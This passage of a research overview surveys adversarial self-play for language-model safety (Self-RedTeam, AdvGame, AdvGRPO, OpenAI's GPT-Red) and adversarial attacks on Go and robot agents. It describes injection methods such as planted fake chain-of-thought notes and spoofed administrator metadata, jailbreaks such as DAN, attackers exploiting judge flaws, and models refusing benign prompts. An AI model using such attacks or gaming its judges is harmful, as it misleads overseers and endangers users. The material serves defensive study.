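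Before each move, the model writes out its reasoning, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The attacker can therefore plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can consider the intent behind a prompt. The main benefit of this hidden reasoning was fewer needless refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, complied with 53% of benign but suspicious-looking prompts after self-play without hidden reasoning and 85% after self-play with it. It also gave in to somewhat more attacks with hidden reasoning, so the version without it seemed safer partly because it refused too much.

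### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof uses a simplified reward of −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose the players are at equilibrium, but some prompt still gets an unsafe reply.
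2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least this well, so the defender's average reward is −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything. A refusal is always safe, so its average reward would be at least 0.
4. The defender could therefore improve by changing only its own strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

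The argument is valid, but "safe" here means that the judge rates the reply as safe. If the judge misses a kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium may still produce it. The argument also depends on the judge never scoring a refusal below zero. In the rewards that Liu and colleagues actually used, refusing a benign prompt earns r_harm − r_refusal, so this condition fails if r_refusal is larger than r_harm.

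There is some evidence that the model did not simply learn to fool its judge. Liu and colleagues trained one version with a different judge, and it still did well when the original judge scored it. Tests with other judges also showed improvement. But these checks would not reveal kinds of harm that all the judges miss.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt as often as it likes, which is why a single failure matters so much. In the actual training, the attacker has to rewrite whichever of about 13,000 seeds it receives, and it is rewarded for staying close to that seed. A failure that can be reached from only one seed barely changes the average reward, just as a rare prompt barely matters in ordinary training. The attacker also gets only one message per round, while a member of the public can build up to a request over a long conversation.

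Another gap is that the proof treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that on one prompt the defender gives a harmful reply, worth −1, 40% of the time and a safe reply, worth 1, the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.2. If the attacker already has other prompts that keep the defender's average reward at 0.2 or less, it gains nothing by switching to this one. The attacker never sends it, so the defender loses nothing by leaving the flaw in place. The game can therefore be at equilibrium even though a user who tries that prompt a few times will probably get harmful help.

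Finally, Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Gradient training moves each player a small step in the direction that helps against the opponent's current strategy, and in some games those steps lead away from equilibrium. In a simple example, the attacker chooses a number x, the defender chooses a number y, and the defender's reward is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With step size η, one round of simultaneous updates gives

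$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

The players circle the equilibrium and get further from it at every step. With η = 0.1 they are about 2.7 times as far away after 200 steps, even though each step improved a player's result against the opponent's last position. Language model training has features that can dampen such spirals, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but nobody has shown that they guarantee convergence. In Self-RedTeam the two roles also share weights, so an update that helps one can disturb the other.

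By the end of training, the defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. But on the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, the version based on Qwen2.5 7B still gave harmful replies 49% of the time. A defender at the theorem's equilibrium would never have given a harmful reply. The model had learned to beat its training opponent but remained vulnerable to other attackers, like the simulated robots that a new adversary could easily knock over.

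### How much the moving attacker helped

The study also trained defenders by reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, which separates the effect of the learning attacker from that of extra safety training. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversations, to preserve their general quality. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful reply from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Fixed test | Original | Trained on fixed prompts | Self-RedTeam |
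|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra safety training, which needed no attacker. Self-play helped further on the first two tests but not on the other two. Its clearest gain was on WildJailbreak, whose plain prompts had supplied the training seeds. Without the practice on ordinary conversations, self-play roughly halved the attack success rates of fixed-prompt training. But both versions became much worse at ordinary chat, with their win rate against a reference model falling from 33% to between 21% and 23%.

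Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut attack success by up to 95%. That figure matches the drop for plain harmful requests to Llama, which succeeded only 6.3% of the time before training and 0.3% afterwards.

Liu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. It succeeded on 30.5% of harmful requests against the original Qwen 7B and on 18.5% against the trained one. X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four of the 50 harmful goals tested. The drop was larger for the 3B model, from 88% to 62%.

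### Two models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, a method that uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The researchers, most of them at Meta, argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted cannot also be a safe defender. Sharing weights could also teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks.

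They also gave up the zero-sum reward. If the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, since gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to turn down a harmful request. That is easier than a real jailbreak and teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead swaps the two goals:

| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
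|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Deflection |

Deflection means engaging with the user while steering towards safe information, and compliance means answering directly. Suppose a judge scores each from 0 to 10 and gives gibberish 0 on both. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would receive the negative of the defender's score, so gibberish from the defender would be the attacker's best result. With swapped goals, the attacker also receives 0 for gibberish, which is its worst result. It does well only by making a harmful request look benign, or the reverse.

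The judge in AdvGame does not give scores, however. It compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them separately. The defender then learns through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

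where y_w is the winning reply to prompt x, y_l the losing one, π the model in training and π_ref the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the original model anchors the new one. The loss falls when training makes the winning reply more likely, relative to the original model, than the losing one. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of attacks, and an attack that changes the meaning of its seed loses to one that preserves it.

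Paulus and colleagues then ran three adaptive attacks directly on the finished models. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a usually unreadable string of characters that makes it comply with a harmful request. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
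|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame defends much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, but no better against GCG. A penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary readable text, so its defender never trains against unreadable strings like GCG's. Paulus and colleagues chose this limit on purpose and suggest a separate filter for unreadable prompts. GCG needs access to the model's weights, which most users of a commercial chatbot don't have, although a string found on an open model may also work on a commercial one.

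The result on DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts is more worrying for a public release, because users have shared them widely. In these prompts, the user tells the model to play a character with no rules. AdvGame reduced their success rate against Llama only from 49.3% to 42.0%, even though its defender withstood most attacks by PAIR and TAP. Three other defences, tested on the closely related Llama 3 8B, kept the success rate of DAN prompts at 1% or less. AdvGame's Llama defender also complied with only 70% of benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 99% for the original model.

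### Which parts of AdvGame mattered

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time, using Qwen. The table gives attack success rates on fixed tests.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

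Training against an attacker that learns roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The comparing judge and weight averaging both mattered more. With weight averaging, a copy of each model that uses a slowly changing average of its recent weights generates the training examples. This steadies training because neither model has to adapt to every sudden change in the other.

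AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam therefore comes only partly from its separate models and swapped goals. One variant kept both features but used scores and a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. Its attack success rates on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN were 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%, compared with 16.8%, 41.1% and 36.3% for Self-RedTeam. The separate models and swapped goals seem to have helped a good deal on WildJailbreak and only slightly on the other two. Both methods also need a good judge. When Paulus and colleagues used a smaller judge model, training rewards rose, which they interpret as the models being trained exploiting the judge's mistakes.

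### Giving the attacker a head start

The variant with scores used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Paulus and colleagues found it unstable. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft made it work with some changes and called their method AdvGRPO.

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. The model makes G attempts, each receives a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

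$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

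In AdvGRPO, a judge scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to how fully it fulfils the request. The attacker earns this score, A, plus a separate reward for writing a coherent prompt that stays on its goal. The defender earns 1 − A on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on benign ones. The algorithm normalises each kind of reward separately before combining them, so that a reward that varies little still affects training. Training alternates between the two models every ten steps.

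The attacker trains alone first. If both models start together, the defender soon resists nearly every attack, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Its replies then earn similar rewards, which gives GRPO little signal to train on. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker. Models with their refusals removed got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 on between 11% and 55% of requests. A 14B attacker trained with AdvGRPO to attack over several turns succeeded on about 90%, and on between 82% and 93% against three models it had not trained against.

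All the defenders in the study were versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained against single-turn attackers of two sizes. The table gives attack success rates against the defenders on fixed tests.

| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| 7B | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| 14B | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

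Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender on every test, though only slightly safer on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that DAN may still have worked so often because the attacker reused a few tricks. General knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but the defender trained against the 14B attacker complied with 89% of benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks, down from 99%.

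Bullwinkel and colleagues report lower rates for AdvGame than for their own method on WildJailbreak and DAN, but they took AdvGame's rates from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. Even the original Qwen model's HarmBench score differs between the two studies (31.6% and 18.8%), so we cannot tell from these numbers which method is better.

The head start probably helped, though the evidence is not strong. Averaged over three training runs, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 32.1% of the time without it and 21.8% with it, but the runs without it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the finished defenders only on fixed prompts, not against their strongest attacker, which adapts over several turns.

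## The largest published test: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Bullwinkel and colleagues got a safer defender when they trained it against a larger attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI published a much larger test of the same idea. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker trained from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a commercial GPT-5 model, which they say makes it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, a family of models released the same month.

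The results are the strongest evidence so far that training against a scaled-up attacker can close blind spots. The defenders in the smaller studies still failed often when the attacks changed, possibly because their training attackers were too weak and their tasks too narrow. If so, training against a much better attacker on many more kinds of task should leave fewer blind spots for the public to find. OpenAI largely found this for prompt injections, but GPT-5.6 was no better than the model before it at resisting jailbreaks.

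### What the attacker controls

Most of GPT-Red's targets are agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search, email or a command line. GPT-Red can change untrusted content that the agent will read, either a single tool result, such as a web page or an email, or a small set of ordinary files. It cannot change the user's request, the way the tools work, or files with special authority, such as a file of the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. An outsider in the real world has similar limits, and can edit a web page but not the search engine that returns it.

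Within those limits, GPT-Red gets more information than most outsiders would. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it is about to alter. It can send a limited number of trial attacks to the defender, and it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response, often with the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. Christiano had recommended giving the adversary this kind of help.

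Each task also comes with a goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. Wallace and colleagues adapted most of the tasks from exercises that OpenAI already used to teach its models to browse, handle email and calendars, call software functions and write code. They paused the defender just before it read some outside content and let the attacker edit that content. OpenAI can turn exercises for new skills into attack tasks in the same way.

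Other tasks involve jailbreaks, or direct injections in an expanded version of IH-Challenge. Some tasks require the attack to be an image. GPT-Red once produced a realistic coffee shop receipt with a malicious web address on it.

### Testing an attack before submitting it

GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file to a tool called defender_model. The tool puts the draft in the agreed place, runs the defender and returns what happened, along with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many versions at once.

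In one example, the defender had to find the first European car brand in the attacker's message. GPT-Red wrote a message that put "Audi" before "BMW", but its headings labeled "Audi" as a raw database row and "BMW" as the attacker's message. GPT-Red then ran a script that tried five variants of this trick five times each. Four variants made the defender answer "BMW" every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four reliable variants.

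Wallace and colleagues tested this approach using an attacker with no special training. They measured the share of IH-Challenge tasks on which at least one of its attacks worked. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more tasks when it revised its attacks in response to the defender's replies than when it made independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

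### The self-play loop

Training GPT-Red repeats seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, a starting set of files and one of several defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker experiments on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
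5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. It checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Both models learn from their rewards.

The checks in step 4 stop the attacker from winning in ways that no real outsider could. For example, they may require an altered tool result to keep the tool's normal format, or limit its length. In the jailbreak tasks, they reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the reply would give the user no new information.

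Some flaws in the scoring still get through. One defender had instructions never to output Unicode symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checking script counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. A defender that learns to avoid this "failure" passes the check but is no safer.

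The two rewards in step 6 are usually not mirror images of each other. Let V be 1 if the attack is valid, S be 1 if it reaches its goal, and T be 1 if the defender completes the user's task, with each being 0 otherwise. For an indirect injection, the rewards are in essence

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = V \cdot S, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1 - S) \cdot T$$

Suppose a malicious email asks the agent to forward a password, and the agent becomes so suspicious that it abandons the user's task. Then S and T are both 0, and neither model earns a reward. A zero-sum scheme would have rewarded the attacker for disrupting the task, a result similar to the gibberish attacks that Paulus and colleagues wanted to avoid. The defender also can't earn a reward by ignoring everything it reads. Training on direct injections often does use zero-sum rewards, because a script can decide which side won.

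### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is called mode collapse, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspected it in their own attacker too. Wallace and colleagues reduced it by adding many defenders, especially ones that were strong against different types of attack.

A made-up example shows why this helps. If one trick beats the only defender 90% of the time, an attacker can keep repeating it for an average reward of 0.9. If there are nine defenders and the trick works on only three of them, repeating it gives an average reward of 0.3. But if each of the other six has its own weakness, an attacker that identifies the defender first and chooses its trick accordingly could still average close to 0.9. GPT-Red's attacks varied largely because of its opponents, whereas AlphaStar's league got varied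 attacks mainly by resetting its exploiters.

Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

Training the defenders also mattered. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others, and it was more prone to mode collapse.

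### Frozen attackers and learning attackers

Guo and colleagues had suggested training attacker and defender together. Wallace and colleagues tried it on the same kind of task, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender and three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them
- a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks with the defender_model tool
- an attacker that learned through self-play

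The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust against direct injections held out of training. This is better evidence that the attacker should learn too than Self-RedTeam provided, since its learning attacker helped on only two of four tests. But the experiment was small and tested only direct injections, so it does not show how much training against a learning attacker helps with indirect ones.

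The attacks also became more sophisticated during training. Early on, the attacker simply told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Each time the defender learned to resist one type of attack, the attacker's success rate dipped, and then the attacker switched to a new type.

In the small game, training cycled because each new lesson replaced the last. To test whether the attacker was forgetting earlier skills in the same way, Wallace and colleagues matched copies of the attacker against copies of the defender, saved at different points in training. Later attackers were nearly always better against every version of the defender, including the oldest, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills.

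### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes two separate stages. OpenAI first trained GPT-Red by self-play against a range of defenders, including OpenAI's most robust models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders. After this training was finished, OpenAI had GPT-Red generate prompt injections and mixed them into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary tasks.

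GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker that had stopped learning. Its training resembles IH-Challenge in this respect, but it used a far stronger attacker and many more kinds of task. The experiment with frozen and learning attackers supports the way OpenAI trained GPT-Red, but it doesn't measure what GPT-5.6 gained. The equilibrium theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't apply either, because GPT-5.6 and its attacker never played towards an equilibrium.

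OpenAI hopes to make up for this by repeating the cycle. Each more robust model gives the next attacker a harder target, and that attacker's attacks then help train the next model. Earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for previous releases, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because it would be just as useful to real attackers.

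### How good an attacker GPT-Red is

Resistance to GPT-Red is meaningful evidence only if GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI compared it with human attackers by recreating scenarios from a public contest in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

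Some of that gap comes from the defender_model tool. Without it, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans. It did much better with the tool, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

A second test used ten tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak private data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had three runs with the same tools, and both could use what they learned on one task in the next. They progressed at a similar pace on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

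GPT-Red also attacked a real business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had set up an agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

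After practising on the copy, GPT-Red achieved all three on the live machine. Its message included false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said new safeguards were being tested. Finding the trick required a specialised model and a simulator, but anyone who had seen the message could presumably have copied it.

### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

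One attack that GPT-Red discovered was the "fake chain of thought". Models like GPT-5.6 write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The attack plants text that imitates this reasoning, and the defender treats it as its own.

In one example, a user asked for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and the agent searched the web for drills. GPT-Red planted a note in a search result, using the clipped style of a model's reasoning to claim that the PDF had to tell parents to wire their fees to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 added the payment instruction to the agenda, while GPT-5.6 identified the note as malicious and ignored it.

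The attack exposed a systematic blind spot. It worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time and reliably fooled a wide range of other models. A group of researchers outside OpenAI also discovered it at around the same time.

The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6. Each percentage is a share of attacks or attempts, not of scenarios.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Resisted by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
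| Fake chain-of-thought attacks, direct | An attacker specialised in them | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Direct injections in held-out settings | GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| Indirect injections in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, with the defender_model tool | Just over 96% |
| The contest's original attacks | People | 100% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mostly GPT-Red | Just over 50% to 89% |

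OpenAI's most quoted figure, a failure rate of 0.05%, or one attempt in 2,000, comes from the second row. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that indirect injections succeeded more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a resistance rate of 96.23% for Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, so 3.77% of attempts worked.

If ten attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed in about 32% of scenarios. The true share is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in the same scenarios. OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards around its commercial products, so the results overstate what a real attacker would achieve.

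The perfect score against human attacks comes from a fixed list of attacks that contestants wrote in 2025 for earlier models and could not adapt to GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Sol resisted 91.0% of the attacks on a second fixed list, which contained known injections delivered through web search and function calls. GPT-5.4 had resisted 69.7%.

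### Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones

The tests in the last row of the table are the most demanding because Wallace and colleagues designed them to differ from the training. For one of these tests, they ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. They then trained GPT-5.6 only on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

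For example, suppose four attacks succeed 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. The model would train on the first two and be tested on the last two. With a random split, the test attacks would be about as strong as the training attacks, and a good score might only show that the model had learned to handle attacks of that strength. The ranked split tests whether training against weak attacks also protects against strong ones, which is closer to what happens when somebody outside the company improves on a known trick. The drawback is that it keeps some of the most useful examples out of training.

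Wallace and colleagues also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search or function calls, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-Red had trained to attack coding agents, but GPT-5.6 never trained on those attacks.

Resistance rose during training on all of these tests, to just over 50% on the hardest and 89% on the easiest. Some of the tests contain mislabelled examples or ambiguous tasks, so no model could score 100% on them. Even so, results this far below 99.95% suggest that GPT-5.6 is much safer against attacks like those it trained on than against stronger or less familiar ones.

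### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

GPT-5.6 came several releases after GPT-5.1, and the two differ in far more than their exposure to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 might resist injections simply because it is more capable.

The jailbreak results count against that explanation. OpenAI tested Sol with attackers that could adapt over a long conversation, and it resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an updated version released in August, reports that the update did no better than its recent predecessors either. If greater ability had been enough to make GPT-5.6 robust, its resistance to jailbreaks should have risen too. Only its resistance to prompt injections rose, and those were the type of attack that GPT-Red had supplied for its training. GPT-Red and its earlier versions therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

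The most important limit of this result for a public chatbot is that the largest improvement in the same comparison was on a kind of attack that most members of the public never attempt, although it can do serious damage when someone does. Ordinary users who want to get round a chatbot's rules mostly try jailbreaks, often over several turns. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images.

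The test is also limited because GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and carried out much of the testing. The 0.05% figure shows that GPT-5.6 learned to handle the tricks GPT-Red uses. A trick that GPT-Red never tries, like attack A3 in the small game, would not affect that score. GPT-Red's range is evidently wide, and the human attacks provide a partial check. But the rules restricted GPT-Red to one place in each task, so it had little chance to practise some methods an outsider could use, such as planting matching lies on several web pages.

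OpenAI says that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests and that normal abilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures for this. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Newer results from the GPT-6 models

OpenAI kept using the method for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

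A test with attacks from outside OpenAI showed a smaller but still large improvement. The security company Gray Swan, which runs prompt-injection contests, used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra. Because GPT-Red did not write these attacks, this is better evidence of real progress than another good score against GPT-Red. The results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks and the way of counting. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in the other test but was still open to attack in about one scenario in twelve in this one.

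Resistance to jailbreaks also improved. OpenAI collected a fixed set of prompts that its attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written to break earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model resisted without the additional safeguards of the commercial products.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
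| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The comparison is biased toward the newer models because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat the older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests, but they show that a model that failed on one in 2,000 direct injections could also fail on more than 90% of jailbreaks of another kind.

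Astra's high scores are harder to dismiss because half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of its training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against new attackers that adapted over several turns and were quite different from those used in training. OpenAI credits new robustness training for the improvement but does not separate GPT-Red's contribution from the rest. It adds that some scores for Luna, a smaller model, may reflect refusing too much.

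The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in November 2026 and resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the two models refuse, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer cannot assume that a new model will resist attacks as well as the last one, even with the same attackers available to train it.

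## The case that blind spots survive: adversarially trained Go programs

Much of the evidence for GPT-5.6's robustness comes from testing it against the attacker that supplied its training material. Adam Gleave and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI favour a harsher test. They train a new attacker against an already hardened system, then measure how often the attacker wins and how much computing power it needed. They conclude that adversarial training increases the computing power an attack needs but does not stop attacks from succeeding. Most of their evidence comes from games.

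### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned two-player sports through self-play. The games included a runner trying to get past a blocker, a kicker taking penalties against a goalkeeper, and two wrestlers trying to knock each other over. The robots had practised against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

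The researchers froze one robot, the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. The opponent had no access to the inside of the victim's network and received a reward only for winning. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

Instead of blocking, the new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The new blocker won 86% of its games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. The new goalkeeper also stayed on the ground. A wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the new wrestler knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but kneeling worked less well against two others.

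To find out why the runner fell, the researchers hid the blocker's position from it. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the one that lay on the ground 99% of the time, so seeing the opponent's posture was causing the failure. An unfamiliar posture alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the running and wrestling games.

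Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the opponent that had beaten it, which cut that opponent's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this opponent lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker, while one that also kept training against the ordinary blocker lost only some of that ability. But when the researchers froze the retrained runners and trained new opponents against them, the new opponents won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over them.

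The researchers saw some progress, because the attacker could no longer win just by confusing the runner. They suggested training against a growing pool of varied opponents. But they reported these results for only one game, and the robots were not very good at their sports, so a more capable system might not have had this weakness.

### How an attacker that plays badly beats KataGo

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, was a good test of that possibility. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it looks ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win. The number of "visits" measures how much it looks ahead, and at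 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it to play good Go. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network without limit but could not read the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

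The first attacker exploited a quirk in the scoring. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker could get it to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They repeated the whole procedure against the patched program, and the next attacker found a much more serious weakness:

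1. The attacker places a small group of stones that KataGo can surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo does nothing to save the ring. It usually gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning until about one move before the attacker captures the ring, when it is too late.

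A human player would capture the small group inside the ring first. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

The same weakness turned up in other Go programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting moves as if each opponent were KataGo.

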